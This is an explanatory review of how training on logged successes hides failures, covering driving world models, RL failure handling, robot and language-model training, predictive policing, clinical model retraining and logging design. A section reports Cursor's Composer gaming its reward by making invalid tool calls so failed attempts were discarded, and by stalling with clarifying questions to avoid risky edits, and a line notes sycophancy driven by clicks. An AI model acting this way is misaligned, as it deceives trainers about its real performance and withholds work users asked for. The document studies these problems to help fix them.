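Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that passed some filter. Driving datasets have this problem because crashes are rare and the people recording the data usually keep dangerous situations from becoming crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests how this affects world models, which generate video of what would happen if the car followed a given path. A planner can use these videos to compare paths.

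The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings that end in a crash and gave each model a frame from half a second before the crash, along with the path the car then took. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, showed a crash in only 9% and 12% of the videos they generated. In many of the others, the car slowed down, contrary to the path it was given, or the vehicle ahead kept pace so the gap never closed, and in one video a van vanished. A new model trained on both accident videos and ordinary driving showed a crash 86% of the time.

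The new model was slightly more likely to show a crash where there was none. It did so in four of 50 similar clips, while Vista and GEM each did so in one. On ordinary driving data, none of the models did so more than 1% of the time.

The researchers also drove a van toward a pedestrian dummy on a cart and tested whether a planner would choose to continue or brake. While the dummy was crossing, a planner using Vista chose to brake in 30% of decisions, and one using the new model always did. Before the dummy moved, the planner using Vista always correctly chose to continue, while the one using the new model chose to brake too early in three of thirty decisions.

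The accident videos may not explain the whole difference. The new model's training also gave extra weight to other road users, and its test crashes came from the same collection as its training crashes. But Vista and GEM produced few crashes whether or not a crash was about to happen, as one would expect of models trained on almost no crashes.

### How Composer avoided its penalties

A driver's recordings omit crashes no matter what the model does. But a model that can influence which of its attempts count may learn to get its failures discarded. Cursor's Composer is the clearest example in production.

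Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call (a command to read a file or run a program). Its model, Composer, learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the penalty for failing them.

To see why training would encourage this, suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6. A broken call leads to no update, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. Each failed attempt makes honest attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to broken calls because they are never penalized. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. With a reward of −1 for a broken call, an honest attempt would be better on any task with some chance of success.

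Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. They don't describe the new reward or say how many users either problem affected.

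Malformed calls can also become more common when training keeps them. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a study of research agents, at first returned an error message after a malformed call and let the agent continue. After about 40 training steps, smaller models often produced so many malformed calls that training crashed. To fix this, the study ended the run at the first malformed call and counted it as a violation.

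### Answers that hit the length limit

Trainers face a similar decision when a language model reaches the length limit before finishing an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the argument for leaving such answers out of training. Penalizing them would also penalize everything the model wrote before the limit, which may have been correct.

*EasyPPO* (2026) found that when unfinished answers were left out of training, the average reward of the finished ones rose, but the share of unfinished answers approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Let $R$ be the reward for an answer to prompt $s$, and $C$ the event that the model finishes the answer. Without the unfinished answers, the value function learns to predict $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, C]$ instead of $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$, and a model can raise $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, C]$ without solving any more problems.

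Suppose a model finishes 60 of 100 answers and gets 30 of them right, a success rate of 50% among finished answers. If 25 of the 30 wrong answers had reached the limit instead, the model would have finished 35 answers and gotten 30 right. Its success rate would appear to rise to 86%, although the number of correct answers hadn't changed.

Using the unfinished answers to train the value function but not the policy reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on coding models, likewise finds that answers get longer faster when trainers leave out more of the unfinished ones. Leaving out all of them gave a quick early gain followed by a decline. Results were better when the researchers kept the unfinished answers that were incorrect or repetitive and left out the rest.

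Whether an unfinished answer should count as a failure depends on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a model on maths and code with a limit that rose in stages. Leaving out unfinished answers helped while the limit was short, but at 32,000 tokens, penalising them worked better and made the answers more concise. A short limit cuts off many good answers, so reaching it is weak evidence of failure. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes ESPO, a method that stops some runs early and treats them as failures. That label was wrong for only 2.7% of the stopped runs, which would have succeeded if allowed to finish.

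### Putting labelled failures back

An alternative to dropping failed attempts is to keep them and label them. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robots on tasks that contain a hidden trap. In one task, a thin card lies flat on a board, and the robot can't pinch it from above. It has to slide the card to the edge and grip the part that sticks out.

They trained two vision-language-action models on successful runs alone, and then on successful and failed runs together. In the combined data, each instruction ended with "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure". In the test, every instruction ended with "Outcome: success". The number of training steps was the same with and without the failed runs. The table shows how many of 31 new versions of the tasks each robot solved within three attempts.

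| Robot model | Successes only | Successes and labelled failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *π*0.5, 30,000 steps | 5 | 3 |
| *π*0.5, 50,000 steps | 7 | 2 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 | 1 |

The numbers are small, but the difference is in the same direction in all three comparisons. The robots trained only on successes also did poorly. In the failures the researchers inspected, the robot made a small mistake, ended up in a situation the demonstrations covered poorly, and did not recover.

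Xie and colleagues did not establish why the failures made things worse. With a fixed number of steps, each failed run takes the place of a successful one. The label also covers the whole run, so if a robot picks up a cube correctly and then drops it in the wrong place, both actions get the same label. RECAP instead labels individual actions by their estimated advantage. The failed runs in LEAF also came from language-model agents controlling the arm, so the robots were learning from mistakes they might not have made themselves.

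A bare "failure" label may also contain too little information. Xie and colleagues had fresh agents retry tasks with misleading shapes or physical properties after a failed attempt. When the researchers revealed the hidden cause, such as a transparent lid on a box, the success rate rose from 43% to 93% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 29% to 71% for GPT-6 Astra. Agents that knew only that the attempt had failed tended to repeat the same choice. The experiment gave models this information in context rather than training them on it, but it suggests that the reason for a failure is worth recording.

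It also matters which system failed. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied a robot with a safety layer, a program that changes the robot's movements to keep it away from objects it shouldn't touch. They ran the robot twice from each of 46 starting states. It succeeded from 40 of them when the safety layer only recorded the changes it would have made, and from 37 when the safety layer made those changes. The changes turned five failures into successes and eight successes into failures.

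Those eight starting states produced 2,400 of the 2,700 failure records from the runs with the safety layer on. Each record covers one control step, so each of the eight runs produced 300 records, the maximum length of a run. The robot would reach for its target and the safety layer would push it away from a nearby object, which could continue until time ran out. A trainer who collected these records to correct the robot's mistakes would mostly get conflicts between the robot and its safety layer.

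Cui and colleagues therefore trained on the runs in which the safety layer only observed. From failed runs, they kept the layer's suggestions from well before the robot got into trouble. On a hard task of picking up an apple, the full method raised the success rate from 8.0% to 34.2%, while training on successful runs alone raised it only to 8.4%. The suggestions can't explain the whole gain, because the rate still reached about 20% when the researchers removed them or made their direction random. On an easier task with a lemon, suggestions with random directions worked better than the real ones.

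This robot works without the safety layer after training. If the layer will stay on, the training data should include its effects. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a safety filter changes the robot's actions and therefore the situations it encounters, and argues for training the robot to do its task in those situations too.

### Learning from failed runs by language models

Training a model to copy failed attempts as though they were successes can make it much worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on unfiltered runs, and its average score on several tests fell from 0.405 to 0.205. Fine-tuning on filtered runs instead raised the score slightly, from 0.405 to 0.421.

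Failed runs can still contain useful steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset of about 25,000 coding runs. Trainers would normally discard 61% of these runs because the final code failed the tests. Slinko and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to mark the harmful steps in 5,000 failed runs. During training, the model still read the harmful steps but was not trained to produce them, so it could learn how to carry on after a mistake without learning to make it.

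| Training data | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 failed runs, all steps copied | 28.5% |
| Both sets, all steps copied | 28.5% |
| Both sets, without the harmful steps of the failed runs | 32.2% |

Training on failed runs alone worked almost as well as training on successful ones, probably because most steps in the failed runs were fine. The best method beat success-only training by 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), but it also used twice as many runs, so the extra data may have contributed. In a check against human labels, Claude's marking caught only 28% of the harmful steps.

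*AREX-2* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) both use failures in training. *AREX-2* keeps only runs that end with a high score, but deliberately leaves in the failed steps to show the model how to continue after a setback. It trains only on the decisions that made progress. *Motif 3* looks for failure-prone decisions in unsuccessful runs, creates similar situations and trains on corrected actions.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes: Negative Reasoning Samples Enhance Out-of-Domain Generalization*, got a more surprising result by training models on complete chains of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. These are the average scores for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, after training on maths problems:

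| Training data | Maths | General reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 39.3 | 53.2 |
| Right answers | 68.2 | 65.9 |
| Wrong answers | 63.8 | 75.8 |
| Both | 67.4 | 76.7 |

Models trained on right answers did better at maths, but those trained on wrong answers did much better in other subjects. Across five models, training on wrong answers raised general reasoning scores by an average of 12 points more than training on right ones. Tian and colleagues think that the wrong solutions contain a lot of valid reasoning and are more varied, which keeps the model from settling on a few templates. Wrong answers may also come from harder problems, so the two sets could differ in more than correctness. When the models trained on general knowledge questions instead, the advantage of wrong answers in other subjects was only one or two points.

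Models learn more from some mistakes than from others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which models learned much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. *ReflectRL* (2026) finds that a model gains more from reflecting on a stronger model's failed attempt than on one of its own.

Some runs marked as failures actually succeeded. *Terminal-World* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, found that suppressing failed runs hurt performance. The researchers then had four language models review 300 runs that an automated check had marked as failed. By majority vote, the models classified 68% of them as successful. These reviews may have been too lenient, but dropping the runs would probably have removed many good examples from training.

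### Penalising wrong answers

In all of these methods, the model learns by copying text. Reinforcement learning can also make a wrong answer less likely directly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) split ordinary training into two parts, one that makes right answers more likely and one that makes wrong answers less likely. Averaged over every possible answer, the two parts have the same effect, because the probabilities add up to one. They differ when the trainer has only a few samples. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that all eight will be wrong. In that case, rewarding right answers has no effect, but penalising wrong ones still makes the model less likely to repeat them.

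Many training methods lose this information. They score each attempt against the average of its group, so if every attempt fails, every score is zero. DAPO, a popular algorithm, replaces such problems with others. *SuperRL* (2025) instead trains the model to imitate a demonstration, if one exists. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, removing a problem permanently also means that nobody will notice if the model later gets worse at it.

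Penalties are riskier when the data comes from an old log. A simple training objective adds up $R(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)$ over the logged runs, where $R(\tau)$ is the reward for run $\tau$ and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the model gives it. A run with a reward of 1 adds at most 0, which it reaches at a probability of 100%, but a run with a reward of −1 adds more and more, without limit, as its probability falls toward zero. Cutting a bad run's probability from 1% to 0.01% gains as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, so training can keep lowering it until the model is damaged. This is less dangerous with fresh data, because once the model stops producing the bad run, training stops penalizing it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing the negative examples puts an upper limit on the objective and makes training stable, which is a good reason for success-only training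 on old data.

### When successes are enough

Whether a trainer can do without failures depends on what the model has to learn:

| Aim | Are successes enough? |
| --- | --- |
| Learn the format of a task | Yes. |
| Do more often what already works | Yes, if the successes are real and the data is fresh. |
| Recover from mistakes | Perhaps, if the log keeps runs that went wrong and then succeeded. |
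| Find the better of two methods quickly | No. Success rates depend on the failures too. |
| Predict whether an action is dangerous | No. The model has to see what danger leads to. |
| Solve a task that the model has never solved | No. The failures help, but the model may also need a correction or a demonstration. |

A model often has to learn the format before reinforcement learning can start. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that had to be trained on good examples first, because reinforcement learning otherwise had nothing well-formed to grade. The guide also warns that a model trained to imitate someone can at best become as good as that person.

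If the model can affect whether an attempt counts, as Composer could, its failures have to count against it even when they contain nothing worth copying. In other cases, a tally of attempts may be enough. For the broken data import, knowing that the assistant tried A 900 times and B 100 times would be enough to show that B is better, without training on any failed repairs.

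## How errors build up over repeated retraining

In the example of the broken data imports, the assistant used the better method less after every round of training, because the log counted many failures of the other method as successes. Any model that learns from records of its own use can get into a loop like this:

1. The model's output affects which cases come up, what people do about them and how they judge the results.
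2. The log records part of this, and trainers select the entries they want to use.
3. They train the next model on those entries.
4. The next model goes into use, and the cycle starts again.

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) uses the term "repeated machine learning" for retraining a model on data that its own predictions have unintentionally shifted. Most training methods assume that the data comes from a fixed source, or at least changes for reasons unrelated to the model.

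An error can persist through repeated retraining for three reasons. People may look only where past records point, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the records. The log may mark failures as successes, and the next model then imitates them. The people who are supposed to correct the model may start to judge cases the way the model does.

### Patrols that follow past records

Some police forces use software that predicts crime from past incidents and sends patrols where the predictions are highest. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study what happens when the patrols' discoveries become the next records. In their simplest model, one officer covers two districts, A and B, and the software works like an urn of coloured balls:

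- Each ball stands for one logged incident, and its colour shows the district.
- Every day, the software draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to that district.
- If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

The other district gets no new ball that day, whatever happens there. This is the selective labels problem, made harder because today's records also determine where tomorrow's are collected.

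Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate. The officer's time should then split evenly, but it settles at a random division, with odds that depend on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every division is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With 90 balls for A and 10 for B, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more, A's share will stay close to 90% however long the software runs.

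If the crime rates differ, the outcome is no longer random. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of balls and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the probabilities that a visit turns up a crime. The probability that the next new ball belongs to B is

$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% in district B, and each district has half of the balls. B then gets 52.4% of the new balls, which matches its true share of the crime. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gets 54.8% of the new ones, and its share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that B will eventually get nearly all the patrols.

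If each district started with 50 balls, B's share would on average reach two-thirds only when the urn held about 150,000 balls, which would take one officer roughly 4,000 years. A one-point difference in crime therefore can't explain why patrols would become lopsided within a few years. Patrols would become lopsided faster if the difference were bigger or if the software stopped using old records.

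Ensign and colleagues simulated predictive policing with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, building on earlier work by Lum and Isaac. They compared two districts, one with 609 past incidents and the other with 379. Estimates of drug use suggested that the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. In their model, drawing a ball from an urn decided which district to patrol, and each incident police found there added a ball for that district. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, which kept the urn small and gave new incidents more influence. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all the patrols were going to the first district. They also simulated PredPol, a real policing program, for a year at a time. Its predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level.

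Their correction is to throw away some of the discovered incidents. The more often the software sends the officer to a district, the more of that district's incidents it drops. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in both districts, and the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B. The officer discovers nine crimes in A and one in B. If the software drops each incident from A with a probability of 90% and each incident from B with a probability of 10%, an average of 0.9 incidents remain from each district. More generally, if $x$ is A's share of the patrols, the new balls for A and B arrive in the ratio

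$$x\lambda_A(1-x) \;:\; (1-x)\lambda_B\,x \;=\; \lambda_A : \lambda_B$$

The patrol shares cancel, leaving only the crime rates. In the simulations, the corrected urn appeared to settle at the right shares. PredPol still fluctuated noisily, but around the right level, and the correction required no change to the program itself. The correction can't help with a district that nobody patrols, because there is no data from that district to keep.

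Reports from residents also counteract the loop, because people can call the police wherever the officer is. When reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives the first Oakland district about 60% of the patrols, which is still more than 56.7% but far from 100%. This result assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't. PredPol seemed prone to runaway feedback even when its data included many reports.

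Medical records can direct doctors' attention in a similar way. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* (2024) points out that doctors look for heart attacks more often in men with "classic" symptoms than in women with "atypical" ones. As a result, they miss more heart attacks in women, so women's symptoms remain underrepresented in the evidence doctors learn from.

*Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* also simulates diseases in which doctors find severe cases more easily than mild ones. Suppose there are 50 cases of each kind, and doctors diagnose 45 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Severe cases then make up 69% of diagnoses. If doctors respond by becoming less alert to mild symptoms and find only 10 of the next 50 mild cases, that share rises to 82%. The disease also appears rarer, although it hasn't changed. This kind of loop can occur without machine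 learning, but a model trained on the diagnoses would become part of it.

### Wrong predictions that come true

A false success can also be a wrong prediction that the log records as right. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, imagine a model that wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. The doctors trust it and offer painkillers instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The death then enters the next training set as a case where predicting death was correct.

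Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with treatment, and the hospital adjusts the model so that it wrongly flags 20% of survivors. If all 180 of them die, the log contains only 720 survivors. The hospital retrains the model on this log and again lets it flag 20% of survivors, which adds 144 people. The new model would flag 324 of every 900 patients who could survive, or 36%, and the one after that would flag 49%, but the hospital's own check would show 20% each time.

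Adam and colleagues simulated a less extreme version with about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, keeping the original, correct records in the training data. The false alarm rate still kept rising when doctors trusted the model completely. The AUC stayed about the same because the model ranked patients in much the same order and only the cut-off moved. A model updated every year did much better than one never updated when there was no feedback, but worse when there was. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, since real doctors don't follow every prediction and a wrong prediction doesn't always kill the patient.

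*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes the same danger with brain-activity tests that predict whether patients will recover. Each use of a new test adds a reading and an outcome to the records, providing the data needed to train a better version. But if a prediction of a poor outcome always leads to a poor outcome, the records don't show the test's false alarms, and the retrained version learns to repeat them.

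### Warnings that work

When a warning saves a patient, the log contains the opposite mistake, because the correct alarm looks like a false one, as with the sepsis warnings. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) makes the general point that if a risk score already guides people's actions, the new score that replaces it will be miscalibrated.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) estimated how much this could matter for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They divided a hospital's records into ten periods and trained the model on one. In the next period, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for some patients the model had correctly flagged. They then retrained the model and repeated the process. They aimed for the model to catch 90% of deaths and measured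 its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag.

The average specificity was 60% when no warning changed an outcome, 48% when 5% of the correct warnings saved a life, and 41% when half of them did. Most of the drop came in the first one or two rounds of retraining, and then performance levelled off. Vaid and colleagues also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to be at low risk, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because of the model. This may account for some of the drop.

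One model can also distort the training data for another. Kidney injury often comes before death in intensive care, so when a model's warnings prevent kidney injuries, fewer deaths are recorded. In data for training a new mortality model, 404 of 1,074 deaths were linked to kidney injury. If half of the correct kidney warnings had worked, the data would have contained 185 fewer deaths. According to the published version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), this kind of interference reduced the mortality model's specificity by 8% to 15%.

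Vaid and colleagues tried either marking or excluding the patients whose care had changed because of a prediction. Each method restored some measures of the retrained model's performance, but not its specificity. The published version concludes that no single way of updating a model seems to work everywhere, and that hospitals may have to record when doctors use a model.

Evidence from a model in real use suggests a smaller effect. CHARTwatch has warned doctors at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Their findings best matched a simulation in which 10% of correct alerts saved a patient. In that simulation, each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, although the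 losses added up. It may help to exclude from retraining the patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate. The retraining was only simulated. Vaid and colleagues also reported their largest losses in specificity, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

A hospital can't avoid the buildup of errors for long by leaving its model unchanged. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) consider updates essential because patients, data and policies change.

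### A model that trains on its own work every night

The medical simulations cover a few updates, or at most about one a year. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp followed small language models that retrained every night. Most of the experiments used Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each day, the model tried to carry out 30 shopping requests, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. At night, the model trained on those attempts and recent ones from earlier days.

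Kongsilp calls each run of this kind a life. The 127 lives lasted from two weeks to a year. The model was regularly tested on an exam of 50 requests that it never trained on, scored from 0 to 100. Its score started at about 13. The table shows average scores, most of them over five lives.

| Who judged the attempts | Simulated users | Day 14 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (no training) | Plain | 14 | Not tested |
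| A check of the purchase | Plain | 63 | 61 after a year |
| The user, with no misunderstandings | Plain | 42 | Not tested |
| The model itself | Plain | 27 | Not tested |
| The model itself, with the user's words in view | Plain | 23 | 5 after a year |
| A separate reader, second version | Realistic | 23 | Not tested |
| A separate reader, third version | Realistic | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

With verified purchases, the score reached about 62 within a week. In the one life that continued for a year, it stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 onward. Models that judged themselves learned quickly at first, then lost most of their gains. In five year-long lives, models that judged themselves with the user's words in view peaked at an average of 52 around day 6. They were back at their starting level by day 14, and three of the five ended the year at 0. Changing how the model stored new learning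 did not prevent the decline.

Kongsilp then tried a separate model as the judge. The judge was given the request and the user's reaction but not the purchase, and it did not change during a life. The users were also more realistic. For example, when the model bought nothing, they politely gave up half the time.

When customers gave up in this way, the second version of the reader sometimes mistook it for praise. In one case, the model failed to buy a pair of loafers, and the customer said "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The reader scored the attempt 100 out of 100. In three of the five lives, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. In the other two, it reached 55 and 57. Customers' thanks were not a measure of success, and neither were the clicks that may have made GPT-4o flattering.

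The loop explains why so few mistakes did so much damage. A first night had at most six lessons, so one bad lesson could make up most of the training. A model that had learned to buy nothing then produced more polite give-ups, and the reader accepted some of those too. In the three lives that collapsed, at least 96% of all lessons were failures.

The third version of the reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had collapsed after a single give-up on the first night.

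The four good lives then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the judge checked the purchase. Kongsilp doubts that the shortage of lessons alone explains the decline, because lives with an earlier version of the reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains until day 14. But the four good lives were also still doing well on day 14, so this comparison is weak evidence. A better test, which nobody has tried, would be to check the purchases but allow only two lessons a day.

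Another experiment used τ²-bench, a customer service test in which the result is stored in a database the customer can't see. The third reader interpreted the customers correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures in which the customer had sincerely thanked the agent. Over 30 days, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 4%.

Even with verified outcomes, the rate fell to 13%. About three-quarters of the lessons concerned airline bookings, which the model found easier than shop orders. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised. The size of these changes is uncertain because each condition had only three lives and there were none without training. Still, the results suggest that a log of real successes can narrow the range of tasks a model does well.

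Across 97 two-week lives in the shop, a higher share of failures among the lessons predicted a lower final score, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean the score always fell as the share rose). The correlation is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures. The first night is a fairer test because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those had final scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 scored 28 or above, and the other, which never learned anything, scored 6.

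All the users were simulated, both models were very small, and the skill was narrow. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of the exam tasks. After two weeks with verified purchases, it bought something in 99%, but the average purchase matched the request slightly less well. It had mostly learned to complete the purchase, and the models that collapsed had mostly stopped completing purchases. One bad lesson might matter much less to a large model that learns many skills from thousands of examples. The judges also differed in more than accuracy, because models retried attempts that a judge had rejected, except when the judge checked the purchase.

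### When people learn the model's mistakes

Real people adapt, unlike Kongsilp's simulated users, who reacted the same way however long a life lasted. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured this by showing people 12 faces for half a second and asking whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

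1. Fifty people called 53% of the sets sad.
2. An image model trained on their answers called 65% of new sets sad.
3. Another group started out at 49.9%. They then judged 300 sets, seeing the model's answer after giving their own. Their own first answers averaged 56.3% sad over the whole session and 61.4% in the last part.

So people had begun to copy the model's bias before they saw its answer for the set they were judging. When people replaced the model in the second step, the bias did not grow significantly, and those who then saw these human answers did not become more biased.

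The model exaggerated the bias because the original answers were unreliable, agreeing with the truth only 63% of the time. If labels are almost unrelated to the faces, a model can match the most labels by always choosing the more common one. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the model on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". The model then called every set sad. When they used correct labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", its bias was only 3 points. They also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgment, so adapting to a model isn't always harmful.

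This task was difficult and had nothing at stake, and the researchers did not complete a second round by training another model on the second group's answers. In medicine, *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* cites a study in which wrong AI advice made radiologists worse at reading mammograms, whatever their expertise. The paper warns that when clinicians accept wrong advice, the algorithm can relearn its own mistakes.

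If clinicians increasingly agree with a model, the model may be improving, or the clinicians may be picking up its errors. A hospital would have trouble telling which from its log. It would need some judgments from people who had not seen the model's advice and, preferably, had not worked with the model for long.

### What makes a loop correct itself

Whether an error grows depends on how much of it passes from one model to the next. A simple way to write this is

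$$e_{t+1} = g\,e_t + b$$

where $e_t$ is the error in round $t$, $g$ is the fraction that the next model inherits, and $b$ is the new error that each round adds. If $g$ is between 0 and 1, the error settles at $b/(1-g)$. With one point of new error per round, that is 2 points if $g$ is 0.5 and 10 points if $g$ is 0.9. If $g$ is above 1, the error grows until something outside the formula stops it.

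The face experiment gives a rough idea of $g$. The first group had a bias of 3 points, the model had 15, and the second group had 6 on average and 11 by the end. The bias grew by a factor of two to four from one group to the next. With the accurate labels, the bias did not grow between the labels and the model, so better data lowers $g$ as well as $b$.

In the simulations by Adam and colleagues, false alarms rose more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgment instead of the model's, and when the hospital retrained the model on all its data, including records from before the model came into use. Training only on the past year's records was one of the worst choices, although an earlier study without feedback had found it the best way to keep up with a change in the hospital's record system. Restarting each round from the pre-trained model, as RECAP does, prevents errors from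 building up in the model's weights but does not remove false successes from the log.

The value of $g$ can also be negative, so that an error in one direction leads to an error in the other. Take the ward where 50% of the flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, but only 20% do so after a warning. Suppose the hospital retrains on the newest records alone, and the model gives a warning only if it estimates a risk above 30%. The new model estimates a risk of 20% and gives no warnings. Doctors no longer treat these patients early, and half of the patients deteriorate. The next model estimates the risk correctly at 50% and starts to warn doctors again, but only because patients have come to harm. If the hospital retrained on all its records instead, the estimate would hover around 30%, and the warnings would repeatedly stop and restart.

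Retraining can reinforce an error when acting on a prediction produces data that seems to confirm it. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw treatment as a result, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct. If a model sends no patrols to a district, officers record no crimes there, and the new data suggests that the district needs no patrols. Similarly, if a user thanks a model without noticing that it bought the wrong item, the failure may be recorded as a success. Correcting these errors requires evidence that is collected whatever the model does, such as residents' calls to the police or a check of what the model bought.

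A model's performance can settle at a bad level over repeated deployments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that earlier work by Perdomo and colleagues examined when performance settles. Even with equal crime rates, the urn model can settle at sending 90% of patrols to one district. The shopping model that collapsed under the third reader stayed at 0 for all 60 days. That reader's input was limited to what customers said, and it had accepted the lesson that caused the collapse. The exam revealed the failure because it checked the purchases.

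## Records and sampling that keep failures visible

The exam in the simulated shop worked because the shop recorded every purchase. In live use, a developer has to decide in advance which facts to store, which attempts to count, and which cases to check when nobody has complained.

### What a log entry needs

Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. A record of the missed grasp states an outcome but not its cause, because the robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. Suppose an operator takes over, picks up the cup by its handle and returns control to the robot. This table compares a poor record of the takeover with a useful one:

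| Field | Poor entry | Useful entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situation | Cup task | Camera images, joint positions and gripper force from 14:02:10 onward |
| Model version | Blank | 3.2 |
| Proposed action | Blank | Lift the arm by 20 cm |
| Executed action | Blank | Open the gripper, turn the wrist, grip the handle, lift |
| In control | Blank | Model until 14:02:13, operator until 14:02:31, then model |
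| Reason for intervention | Blank | "Cup slipping", chosen by the operator after the run |
| Outcome | Success | On the rack, with help (camera check, 14:03); clean: unknown |

A trainer using the poor entry would count the attempt as the robot's own success. The useful entry shows that the robot was about to lift a cup it hadn't secured, and it includes a correction.

An entry's provenance, the record of where its data came from, consists of the model version, the proposed and executed actions, and the person or model in control. The recorded reason for an intervention is only what the operator believed, so an engineer who later finds the real cause should add it separately.

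An outcome needs a date and a source because different checks establish different things. Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper doesn't confirm a secure grasp, and that the right washing motions don't show a cup is clean. If nobody has checked the cup, the log should contain "unknown". A blank could mean that nobody looked, that the check failed or that the question didn't apply, and a program may read it as "no problem". If a customer returns the cup as dirty the next day, the log should record that as a second dated outcome and keep the first, so trainers can see what people knew at the time.

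Records of work shared between people and software need further fields. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes recording when authority passes from one party to another, when a person checks the work, how people repair misunderstandings and who owns the final decision. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion about roles, which a list of inputs, outputs and errors doesn't reveal. It illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and a public case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, so the proposal's value in a working company is still untested.

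### Counting every attempt

The system should create a log entry when an attempt starts. If it creates entries only after a result, the log will miss crashes, customers who leave and tool calls that a program discards.

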